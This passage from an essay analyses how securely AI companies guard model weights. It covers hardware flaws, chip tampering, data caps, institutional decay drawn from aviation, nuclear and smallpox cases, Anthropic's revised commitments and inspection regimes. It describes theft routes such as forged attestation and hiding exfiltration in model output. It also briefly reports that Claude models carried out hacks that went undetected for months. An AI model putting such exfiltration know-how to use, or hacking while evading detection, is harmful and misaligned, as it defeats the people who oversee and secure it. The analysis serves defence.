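The k/t law for software assumes that programmers fix each flaw as they find it, but they often can't fix flaws in chips. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that no update could repair the memory encryption in its existing processors. Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a hardware fix. Discovering such a flaw therefore raises the risk at once, and the risk stays high until the company replaces the chips.

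The increase can also come years after the first warning. In 2021 AMD disclosed a flaw in one generation of its server processors without giving technical details, and nobody knew whether attackers could use it. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) combined it with a second weakness to build a working attack. They extracted the secret from which the processor derives its attestation keys, and could then forge attestation reports for any firmware version. The attack requires full control of the host's software but no physical access. The flaw is in code that can't be changed after the chip is made. For five years, the risk from this flaw probably looked lower than it was.

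Suppose a company's yearly risk of catastrophic access is 0.1 percent with its current chips. Each year there is a 10 percent chance that someone finds an unfixable flaw, which raises the risk to 2 percent from the next year on. The company replaces all its chips with a new design every five years. On average, the yearly risk climbs from 0.1 percent to about 0.75 percent by the fifth year, drops back when the new chips arrive, then climbs again. The total risk over thirty years is about 12 percent, compared with 3 percent if nobody finds a flaw. Replacing flawed chips after one year would lower the total to about 8 percent, if the company could afford it and the manufacturer had a better design available.

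Newer chips may not be more secure. Intel writes that the two earlier attacks of 2025 were specific to its third-generation server processors, but researchers then extended one of them to the fourth, fifth and sixth generations. An older Intel design for personal computers had resisted this type of attack because it encrypted the same data differently each time. Intel dropped that feature from its server chips, making them easier to attack, as it raised the amount of memory they could protect from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

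For the yearly risk to keep falling, each generation would have to start out safer than the last, or flaws would have to become rarer. A secure weight module might make flaws rarer because it would have fewer parts to go wrong. But it would also be new and untested, and AI is making it easier to search any design for flaws.

### Chips altered before delivery

A spy agency could also alter a chip before the company receives it. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who can modify a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. The agency might also tamper with a shipment on its way to the data center.

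The standard calls for companies to test a sample of their AI chips before accepting them, for example by checking that the chips reject unsigned firmware. It also recommends inspecting critical parts with X-rays and electrical tests. Sampling works well if an attacker altered every chip in a way that the tests can detect, but badly if only a few chips were altered. If 10 chips in a shipment of 10,000 were altered, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them about 10 percent of the time. A careful attacker would also design the change to pass the tests.

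Buying from several suppliers would limit the damage, and the standard recommends it where possible. But Jain and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at about 92 percent. A backdoor in Nvidia's designs, or the theft of its root keys, would cause security failures at nearly every frontier developer at once.

Each delivery carries this risk, so it need not fall as a company gains experience. If each delivery had a 0.05 percent chance of bringing in successfully altered chips, four deliveries a year would add about 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk. If that amount stayed constant while other risks fell, it would make up a growing share of the total. A company that expanded quickly would take more deliveries each year, so its risk from them would rise.

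Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, wants the US government to map the whole supply chain, including shipping routes, list trusted suppliers and perhaps pay for domestic production of the most critical parts. A company can also arrange its defenses so that they don't depend too heavily on any one supplier. An attacker with a backdoor inside an enclave still has to get the weights past the data cap. Redwood Research suggests monitoring the outgoing cable with several separate devices, some made by a different manufacturing process. A device that only counts bytes is simple enough for a company to build itself, unlike an AI chip.

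### Cost, distributed training and customers

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars, and doubts that companies would build them without government support. A company that did so alone would fall behind competitors who spent the money on more chips. Nevo proposes starting with small pilot facilities that run models but don't train them. These would test the designs cheaply, and could house a model found after training to be too dangerous for an ordinary data center. Thiergart and colleagues point out that security features take years to design into a chip, so companies can't get them in an emergency unless they told their suppliers years earlier what they needed.

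Distributed training is harder to combine with an enclave. Companies increasingly want to train one model across several data centers, whose chips have to keep exchanging updates. Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate that for a model with 671 billion weights, each exchange moves about 1.34 terabytes and might be needed about every ten seconds. At 1 megabyte a second, a single exchange would take more than 15 days.

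Newer training methods need fewer exchanges. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested one in which each group of chips works alone for 500 steps before sharing its results, and total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Training the larger model this way would still require exchanging 1.34 terabytes about every 83 minutes, nearly 270 times what the cap allows.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative option, that couriers could carry encrypted disks between sites once a day. But each update is as large as the weights themselves, so daily shipments would give a thief cover for removing a full copy. A company could avoid the problem by training its most dangerous models in one place, if it can get enough chips and electricity there. The draft also leaves open whether any long-distance link can be made safe against the most capable states.

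Serving customers conflicts with the enclave more directly, because the SL5 network has no outside connection. Thiergart and colleagues reply that they are mainly concerned with a company close to automating its own AI research, which would earn more by using its best model internally than by selling public access to it. Such a company could sell a weaker model from ordinary servers. This arrangement may suit a few models for a limited time, but a company that depends on selling its best model will not easily accept it.

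Redwood Research looked for a way to cap the total data leaving a company's servers while still letting customers use the model. It reasoned that a top model might produce about as many tokens in its lifetime as it has weights. If so, the company could set the cap below the size of the weights file, and even an undetected thief could never copy out the whole file.

That estimate now looks too low for a popular model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin cite speeds of up to 10,000 tokens a second per chip for the 671-billion-weight model. At that rate, a group of 72 chips would produce a trillion tokens in 16 days. A hundred such groups would send out 144 megabytes a second, enough to carry 2 terabytes in under four hours.

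Compressing the model's output can allow a much lower cap, which would slow theft again. Redwood Research proposes keeping a weaker model, whose theft the company could tolerate, on both sides of the cap. The weaker model predicts what the stronger one will write, so the servers need to send only the corrections. In the most optimistic case, each token would take a tenth of a bit. The hundred groups of chips would then need only 0.9 megabytes a second, and the theft would again take almost 26 days. The company could also keep the stronger model's intermediate reasoning on the servers and send only final answers.

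Redwood Research gave the proposal about a 25 percent chance of cheaply ensuring that thieves would have to enter the building, and about a 60 percent chance of being a useful defense even without that guarantee. Both guesses date from 2024, before models wrote long chains of reasoning and worked as agents for hours at a time. Models now produce more output, which makes a tight cap harder to work within, although much of that output never has to leave the enclave.

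## Whether institutions keep their controls

Controls such as data caps and two-person rules work only while an organization keeps funding and following them, perhaps through decades in which nothing seems to go wrong. An engineer can raise a data cap in minutes when customers complain about slow answers, and a custodian can stop reading the requests that need a second person's approval.

Suppose a company's new controls bring the yearly risk down to 0.1 percent. If the company maintains them fully, the cumulative risk over thirty years is 3 percent. If neglect instead makes each year 10 percent riskier than the one before, the yearly risk reaches 1.6 percent in year 30 and the cumulative risk is 15 percent. Even with this neglect, the chance of getting through the first ten years without catastrophic access is above 98 percent, so the company would have little reason to notice that its controls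 were weakening.

### How shortcuts become normal

The best-known account of such a decline is sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. The rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets had let hot gas escape. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that engineers at the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle took off at 36°F.

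Vaughan found in the records that NASA had a clear procedure for such decisions and followed it consistently, although she had expected to find that managers had broken the rules. After earlier flights, engineers had found damaged O-rings, studied the damage, made repairs and formally accepted the remaining risk. But each time, NASA compared the new damage with what it had accepted before, not with the original design standard, so it came to accept more and more damage. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. The shuttle's 24 safe returns seemed to confirm NASA's judgment, although even at a 4 percent risk per flight, the chance of 24 safe returns would have been better than one in three.

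An auditor who checked only whether NASA followed its procedures would have found little wrong. A company guarding model weights could weaken its controls in the same way by approving one exception to its data cap, seeing no theft, and treating that exception as the starting point for the next request.

NASA reformed after Challenger, but in 2003 it lost the shuttle Columbia and another seven people. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had struck the wing at launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003), foam had come off the same part of the tank on 10 percent of the flights with visible evidence. A few days after the disaster, the shuttle program's manager held up a piece of foam and said, "We were comfortable with it," according to Vaughan's paper on both accidents.

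The board also held the White House and Congress partly responsible for the constraints NASA worked under. Money for prevention is easy to cut because, when security works, there are no incidents to show why it was needed. If a cut raises the yearly risk from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, a manager who makes it and changes jobs three years later has a 98.5 percent chance of leaving before any catastrophic access occurs, and can show three years of savings.

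Institutions also lose knowledge when staff leave. New staff learn a procedure from their colleagues, including any shortcuts, and may never hear the reason for the slower original. Fast growth has a similar effect, because if a company doubles its staff every year, at least half of its people have been there for less than a year.

### Six nuclear warheads at Minot

On August 30, 2007, a B-52 bomber carried six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana without its crew knowing. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) examines how this happened. The Air Force was moving cruise missiles to Barksdale after removing their warheads. The bomber was to carry twelve missiles, six on a mount under each wing. Staff at Minot decided to swap one set of six for missiles with parts closer to their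 expiry dates. They changed the movement plan but not the documents crews used in their daily work, so the crews fetched the original six, which still had their warheads.

The rules required four groups to check the missiles: the crew that opened the storage building, the crew that towed the missiles, the crew chief at the aircraft and the aircrew. None did so properly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* adds that the aircrew inspected only one of the two sets of missiles, the harmless one. The warheads then sat unnoticed at Barksdale for nine hours, until a crew there followed the procedure and found them.

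If each of the four groups had an independent one in 100 chance of missing a live warhead, all four would miss it once in 100 million times. If each group skips its check half the time, all four fail one time in sixteen. At Minot the checks had weakened together over the years:

| Control | Earlier practice | By 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| First check of the missiles | About 45 minutes, before any other work began | Crews hooked up the trailer while the check was still going on |
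| Marking missiles without warheads | Placards on several sides and orange cones | One sheet of paper |
| Handing missiles to the next crew | Signed document listing serial numbers | No formal document |
| Most senior Air Force headquarters officer focused mainly on nuclear forces | Two-star general | Colonel |

Crews made the changes to save time, without adequate review by anyone above base level. Some people no longer thought that "verify" meant looking at the missile. Inspectors missed all this, partly because an inspection sometimes required a unit to prepare only one aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*, Larry Welch, the retired general who led the inquiry, told senators that inspections had shrunk in scope until they no longer demonstrated readiness.

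In 1995 an advisory committee warned the Pentagon that the bomber units still had plenty of nuclear experience but would soon lose it through turnover unless the Air Force deliberately renewed it. Reports in 1998 and 2006 raised similar concerns. By 2007 most of the people handling the bombers' nuclear weapons had never served on nuclear alert, and bomber crews typically estimated that the nuclear mission made up 5 to 20 percent of their work. Nearly half of the posts in one nuclear headquarters unit were empty.

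The crews of land-based missiles and submarines kept their focus much better than the bomber crews, although the Cold War had ended for them too. Nuclear weapons were still their units' main job, while the bomber units had taken on many others. This suggests giving custody of the weights to a team with no other duties, though such a team's standards can slip too. In 2014 the Air Force discovered that dozens of missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been involved in cheating on proficiency tests.

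More inspections do not always help. Kristensen's *Defense Science Board* describes a review three and a half years after the Minot flight that found progress but recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units. This is compatible with Welch's complaint that inspections tested too little, because preparing for narrow inspections can leave a unit less time for its work.

### Smallpox in a cardboard box

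Crews at Minot neglected an existing procedure, whereas a government laboratory in Bethesda, Maryland, had no procedure for finding dangerous material that earlier staff had left behind.

Under a 1979 agreement, laboratories around the world had to destroy their smallpox virus or send it to one of two official sites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Smallpox find was among hundreds of other long-lost vials, FDA says* (2014). The two sites today are the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and a laboratory near Novosibirsk in Russia. On July 1, 2014, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scientist clearing out a shared cold room before a move found 12 cardboard boxes that belonged to nobody. They held 327 vials, six of them labeled as smallpox virus. The CDC later grew live virus from at least two.

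The agency's own review, FDA (2016), dates the vials to between 1946 and 1964. The building dates from 1968, so someone must have brought the boxes in from elsewhere. In 1972 the FDA took over the division that worked there, and by 1992 several of its laboratories shared the cold room. No one person was responsible for the room's contents. The FDA did not make a complete inventory of its laboratories in 1980, after smallpox was eradicated, or in 2003, when new federal rules on dangerous germs took effect.

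The investigators never learned who owned the vials. Bernard's *Report of the Blue Ribbon Panel* found no sign of malice and listed missed opportunities to find the samples sooner. The Scientist's *Smallpox Kerfuffle Reveals Biosecurity Problems* quotes the panel's finding that people who used the room knew whom to call in an emergency but did not consider abandoned boxes an emergency. The official count of two smallpox sites was wrong for more than thirty years, though no one had lied.

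A forgotten copy of model weights would be harder to find than a forgotten sample, because it takes up no shelf space and nobody has to move it when the company changes buildings. The FDA's remedies would still work for weights. The agency now makes a named person responsible for each storage unit and requires departing scientists to hand over or destroy their samples. It also planned unannounced audits. An AI company could assign every copy of its weights to a named employee, who would have to transfer or delete it before leaving.

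### Anthropic's changing commitments

AI companies have revised their rules within three years, publicly and for stated reasons, whereas the bomber crews gradually weakened theirs over a decade or more, largely without noticing.

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company to stricter safeguards, including against theft of the weights, if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. It called the sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If it could not meet the next level in time, it would pause development.

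Anthropic narrowed its security commitment in May 2025. According to the changelog in Anthropic (2026), the ASL-3 security standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Eight days later, Anthropic applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The narrower commitment may have more accurately reflected what the company could do, but it left out some of the people most able to take the weights.

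In a much larger revision on February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It also moved RAND's SL4, the security level meant to stop most state-sponsored groups, from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry. In exchange, it promised a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections.

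Anthropic (2026) gives three main reasons for changing its safety restrictions. First, tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the thresholds had done little to persuade anyone else to act. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, the company might find the strictest safeguards impossible to achieve alone, as RAND had written of SL5. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive also told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

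Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, worry that the company is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risk. Under the old policy, releasing one without the required safeguards would have been an obvious breach and drawn public scrutiny. Under the new policy, Anthropic can state in a published report that the risk is too high and still release the model. The company also sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

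Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see the revision more favorably than they had at first. The old promise let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep.

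Other critics were harsher. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. In a second post, thezvi objects that Anthropic promises a good argument for each release but decides for itself whether the argument is good.

Required security no longer has to rise as models improve, which is the most important change for the yearly risk of theft. If a company stays at ASL-3 while its models attract more capable thieves, its yearly risk grows even if it keeps all its promises. Anthropic says it will adopt stronger measures if competitors do so at similar cost, but that helps only if some company adopts them first.

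Anthropic did slow down later in the year. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that on November 30 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said no particular incident had prompted it. The company had also postponed some releases and limited its own staff's use of one model, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). So a company can pause without having promised to, but a voluntary pause is weak evidence of what it would do in a year when a rival was about to overtake it.

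### Promises without numbers

Like Anthropic, OpenAI made its commitments depend on competitors. In April 2025 it wrote into its framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every company does this, one company's lapse can lead the rest to lower their requirements.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new research.

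The frameworks were especially weak at defining how much risk a company would accept. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on this, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without a clear justification. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

A stated limit makes it easier to see when protection weakens. If a company promises only "appropriate" protection for its weights, it is hard to show that this year's protection is worse than last year's. The company may gradually relax its controls, as NASA did, by comparing each exception only with the one before. A promise to keep the yearly risk of theft below 0.1 percent would give auditors a fixed standard. They could not measure the risk precisely, but the company would have to defend its estimate.

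The low scores warrant some caution because Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written down, which may be better or worse than what they do. The researchers also acknowledge that AI risk management is a young field. A company may also withhold security details to keep them from thieves.

### Fifty years of safer flying

Some institutions have reduced a dangerous risk for decades. Commercial aviation has the best data. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and Jan Reig Torra calculated the chance that a passenger boarding a commercial flight anywhere in the world would die on it:

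| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell by about 7 percent a year for nearly half a century. If the yearly risk of weight theft started at 2 percent and fell at that pace forever, the cumulative risk would level off at about 25 percent.

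Total deaths fell more slowly, because people fly far more. Airlines carried roughly 400 million passengers a year in the early 1970s and about 4.5 billion in 2019. At the rates in the table, that means about 1,100 deaths a year in the earlier period and 330 in the later one, a decline of 2.7 percent a year. The total also matters when the goal is to prevent any catastrophic theft. If the combined risk from all AI companies started at 2 percent and fell by 2.7 percent a year, the chance of at least one theft would eventually reach about 53 percent.

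Better engines, navigation and training made flying safer, and airlines knew what to improve because investigators used wreckage and flight recorders to explain crashes. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes independently of the airlines and their regulator. Under international rules, investigators aim to prevent future crashes rather than assign blame.

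Airlines also learned to share reports of near misses. In 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. About six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The government then created a confidential reporting system. NASA has run it since 1976 because pilots did not trust the regulator, which could punish them. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The system has received more than two million reports.

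Reports help only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found that helicopters and airliners near the airport had come within about a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times in just over three years before the collision. The Federal Aviation Administration had the data but had kept the helicopter route open.

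Hijackings resemble weight theft more closely than crashes do, because hijackers choose their methods to get past the defenses. Hijackers took over about 160 commercial flights in the United States between 1961 and 1972. In January 1973 airports began to screen every passenger, and hijackings fell from around thirty a year to a few. On September 11, 2001, hijackers got around the screening with small knives, which the rules allowed on board, and relied on crews trained to cooperate. The accident record improved steadily, whereas screening produced a sudden drop in hijackings that was followed by a new kind of disaster.

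### From 75 smallpox laboratories to two

In the mid-1970s the World Health Organization found about 75 laboratories that held smallpox virus and began asking them to give it up. In 1978 the virus escaped from a laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England and killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked in the same building. Her death made it harder for other laboratories to argue for keeping their samples. By the end of 1983, only the American and Soviet collections remained on the official list.

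Suppose each laboratory had an independent 0.1 percent yearly chance of a leak. With 75 laboratories, the chance of at least one leak would be 7.2 percent a year and 90 percent over thirty years. With two, the chances would be 0.2 percent and 5.8 percent. But after the last transfer, the yearly risk stops falling unless the two remaining sites keep getting safer.

WHO teams inspect both sites every two years. In 2019 a gas explosion injured a worker at the Russian laboratory during repairs, though the authorities reported that no dangerous material was involved. The official list covers only declared samples. It left out the Bethesda vials and, according to Ken Alibek, a secret Soviet program that produced smallpox as a weapon. Alibek had been one of the program's leaders and moved to the United States in 1992.

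Few laboratories still needed the smallpox virus, because the disease was gone and vaccine makers use a different virus, so laboratories could give it up. AI companies, by contrast, earn their income from their weights and want copies in more data centers.

### A ceremony that people would miss

The internet's naming system turns a name, such as a bank's web address, into the number of the right computer. Operators sign the entries with cryptographic keys to stop forgers from sending people to the wrong computer, and trust in those keys depends on a single key at the top. The nonprofit ICANN keeps this key in hardware security modules at two sites, in Virginia and California.

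Since 2010, people have gathered at one of the sites about four times a year to use the key. ICANN has seven outside volunteers for each site, and the device works only if at least three take part. ICANN publishes a script in advance, streams the ceremony online and records every departure from the script, while an outside auditor watches.

The procedure has survived disruptions. In February 2020 a safe would not open, and ICANN postponed the ceremony until technicians could drill through the lock. Two months later, the pandemic kept the volunteers at home. Some had sent ICANN the keys to their deposit boxes in tamper-evident bags, and ICANN staff performed the ceremony while the volunteers watched by video. The staff also made enough signatures for nine months instead of the usual three, in case travel remained impossible. ICANN announced and recorded these serious exceptions, so they did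 not quietly become routine.

Neglect of the ceremony would also become public quickly, unlike neglect of the controls at Minot. The signatures expire, so if ICANN stopped holding ceremonies, computers that check the signatures would begin to reject internet addresses within months.

An AI company could make neglect of its own controls equally visible. The hardware around a weight enclave could stop running the model after 90 days unless several custodians and an outside inspector had checked the controls and signed a renewal. The company would be under heavy pressure to sign on day 89, and an inspector might give in. But someone would have to approve the lapse by name, whereas controls can now lapse without anyone deciding to let them.

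The ceremony has gone sixteen years without a known theft, but a record that short rules out only yearly risks above about 17 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. ICANN also has an easier job than an AI company, because it needs its key for only a few hours each year and can replace a stolen one.

### Why weight theft is harder to learn from

The three examples differ from weight security in ways that affect what a company can copy:

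| | Aviation accidents | Smallpox stocks | Key ceremonies | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How a failure comes to light | A crash | People fall ill | Signatures expire, or observers object | Possibly never |
| Opponent who adapts | Rarely | States that hide stocks | Yes | Yes |
| Who checks | Independent investigators | WHO inspectors | Volunteers, an auditor and the public | Mostly the company |
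| Commercial pressure to relax | Strong | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Trend in the risk | Fell about 7 percent a year per passenger | Fell sharply once | Not measured | Not measured |

Aviation safety improved steadily under strong commercial pressure, which shows that competition alone doesn't make decline inevitable. But aviation had a constant supply of accidents and near misses to learn from, and the physical causes of crashes don't adapt to new safety measures as thieves do. A company may not know that its model weights were stolen, and if it finds out and closes the route the thief used, the next thief may use another.

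Weight security could adopt aviation's habit of studying near misses. It could also cut the number of sites that hold weights, as countries did with smallpox virus stocks, and adopt a procedure like the key ceremonies, where the system stops working if people neglect the procedure. None of these measures would automatically make the risk fall.

### Outside inspection and incident reporting

In the example at the start of this section, neglect raised the thirty-year risk from 3 to 15 percent. If outside inspectors fully restored the controls every five years, the risk would be 3.6 percent. Inspection can therefore prevent most of the added risk from slow decay, even if it never makes the controls better than they were when new.

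Inspections work only if inspectors notice when controls have decayed. Inspectors at Minot Air Force Base missed the decay because they tested too little. Inspectors of an AI company should arrive without warning, watch people do real work, and try to get a dummy file past the controls. They should also compare the controls with the original standard, not with their state at the previous inspection.

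In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the law to require AI companies to have evaluators working inside them with "employee-like access". Anthropic has already brought in several, including METR, SecureBio and Accenture. Evaluators with such access could see everyday shortcuts that a visitor would miss. They might also get used to those shortcuts, as employees do, and each evaluator with access to the weights is another possible insider threat.

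An inspector whom a company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic has proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, so that a company could not choose a lenient one. *AI Security Priorities* ranks methods for auditing AI companies seventh in importance. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits, and the agenda discloses this conflict of interest.

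They ranked sharing information about incidents and threats second. Such sharing seems to have helped after the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records and find hacks by Claude models that it had missed for months.

Anthropic's proposal would give companies 15 days to report serious security incidents to a government agency. California already has a 15-day rule for critical safety incidents, but its definition of these covers theft of weights only if the theft results in death or injury. If an intelligence service stole a company's best model and no one was hurt, the company might have nothing to report under that clause. A report made only after someone was hurt would come too late to help other companies fix the same vulnerability.

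A better rule would cover thefts, attempted thefts and serious near misses, whether or not anyone had come to harm. Like the aviation system, it would need to protect those who report honestly from punishment and send their reports to a body other than the regulator. It would also need more secrecy than aviation, because publishing the details of a near miss would help future thieves. The agency could send the details to other developers first and publish only counts. Even this rule would miss any intrusion that the company had not detected.

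### Legal duties

Anthropic's main argument for dropping its pause was that one company cannot carry the burden of safety alone while others race ahead. A legal duty on every developer would address this problem. Williams and Freund point out that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Amodei now proposes that governments block the training or release of models that reach certain abilities without matching improvements in safety and security.

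Laws that rely on companies' own promises are much weaker. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that it allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. A company can avoid the fine by promising less. The fine is also small for a developer the size of Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026.

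Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests more specific duties. Developers would have to secure their whole development environment against outsiders and insiders, share the details with a government agency and test their defenses regularly. To keep controls from gradually weakening, the law would also have to specify how capable an attacker the defenses must withstand, and raise that standard as models become more dangerous. The standard could be based on RAND's security levels, but few companies could meet SL4 today, and regulators would be likely to grant exceptions if nobody could meet the deadline.

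Regulators also weaken over time. After ten years without a theft of model weights, an agency will struggle to defend its budget, and its best engineers can earn far more at the companies they inspect. A law could slow this by funding the inspectors through fees on developers and by requiring a public vote before anyone can weaken the standard.

### Government custody and fewer sites

A government could take over guarding the most dangerous weights, as it guards nuclear warheads. It can investigate employees more thoroughly than a company can, draw on intelligence about foreign spies, and protect a building with soldiers. It would also face less pressure to loosen controls for customers.

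The closest precedent for a stolen model is worse than the cases of the Minot warheads and the Bethesda vials, which were both in government hands. In 2016 a CIA programmer stole the agency's hacking tools from the unit that built them. In an internal report, which Senator Ron Wyden released in 2020, the CIA estimates that the thief took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data. Staff had shared administrator passwords, and the unit had no effective controls on removable disks, because it had put building new tools ahead of securing them. The CIA learned of the loss only when WikiLeaks announced it a year later. The agency acknowledges in the report that it might still not know about the theft if a foreign state had taken the tools and kept quiet.

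Custody also brings the weights closer to people who might misuse them. Suppose it cut the risk of theft from 2 to 0.5 percent a year, but added a constant 0.3 percent chance a year that officials would seize the model for their own purposes. The cumulative risk over thirty years would fall from 45 to 21 percent, but better guards would not reduce the risk of seizure, so the yearly total could not fall below 0.3 percent. A threshold scheme could lower that minimum for stored models by dividing the key among the government, the company and an independent body. A government determined to take the weights could still compel the other holders to cooperate, unless some of them lived abroad.

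Of these proposals, reducing the number of sites has the strongest historical support and depends least on continued diligence. Just as a laboratory that has destroyed its smallpox no longer has to guard it, a data center that no longer holds dangerous weights doesn't need inspectors, custodians or a budget to keep them safe. Governments could limit the most capable models to a few licensed facilities, and the companies could share the cost of guards and enclaves that none would pay for alone.

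The companies would resist, because they compete partly on how quickly and cheaply they can serve customers from many places. Shared facilities would also expose several companies' models to the same failure. A limit that only some countries accepted would not change where the others kept their weights, just as the official list of two smallpox sites never included the Soviet weapons program.

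## How long a model must be guarded

A model must be guarded from the day it becomes dangerous, which may be months before its release, until outsiders can download or build one just as capable. After that, a thief gains little by stealing it. The thirty-year and hundred-year totals in earlier sections assume that the same weights stay dangerous throughout.

### How far open-weight models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that scores models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, it finds when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 64 days after the release of Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model it matched. Kimi was still the best open-weight model on December 3, so the gap had grown to 93 days.

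Other measures mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. Two studies looked only at hacking skill: the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

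| Measure | Lag behind the best closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open-weight model, December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| General ability, best American open-weight model, December 2026 | 6 months | Raschka |
| General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
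| Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on hacking, so the gap seems to have narrowed. But AISI warns that its result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will soon repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

The real guarding period is probably longer than most of these figures. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and thieves can steal a model before its release. Public tests may also understate how far open-weight models lag. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public, but 8 to 10 months on private tests.

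These studies also look backward: they measure how long ago the best closed models were at the level open-weight models have reached now. A company guarding its newest model needs to know how long open-weight models will take to catch up with it; scaling01 draws this distinction in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* By Mozilla's estimate, closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can, and the length that open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months. At that rate, open-weight models would match today's best closed models in about three months, less than the backward-looking gap of 4.4 months. Catching up could take much longer if Chinese developers run short of chips.

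A model must be guarded until someone not only builds an equally capable one but also publishes its weights. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes Alibaba and Meta as having wavered between open and closed releases. Chinese models, which include most of the best open-weight ones, have trailed American models by as much as 14 months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and a few more months can pass between the end of training and release. A cautious company might therefore plan to guard a model for 18 months.

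### How fast rebuilding gets cheaper

A model must be guarded until outsiders can afford to train an equal one, unless somebody publishes one first. Better methods steadily reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a halving about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or roughly a threefold fall each year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates anything from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, and describes the method as quite unreliable.

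Suppose the computing for a dangerous model costs $1 billion today. It would cost $1 million in a little over six years if the cost fell threefold each year, in three years if it fell tenfold, and in about 20 months if it fell sixtyfold.

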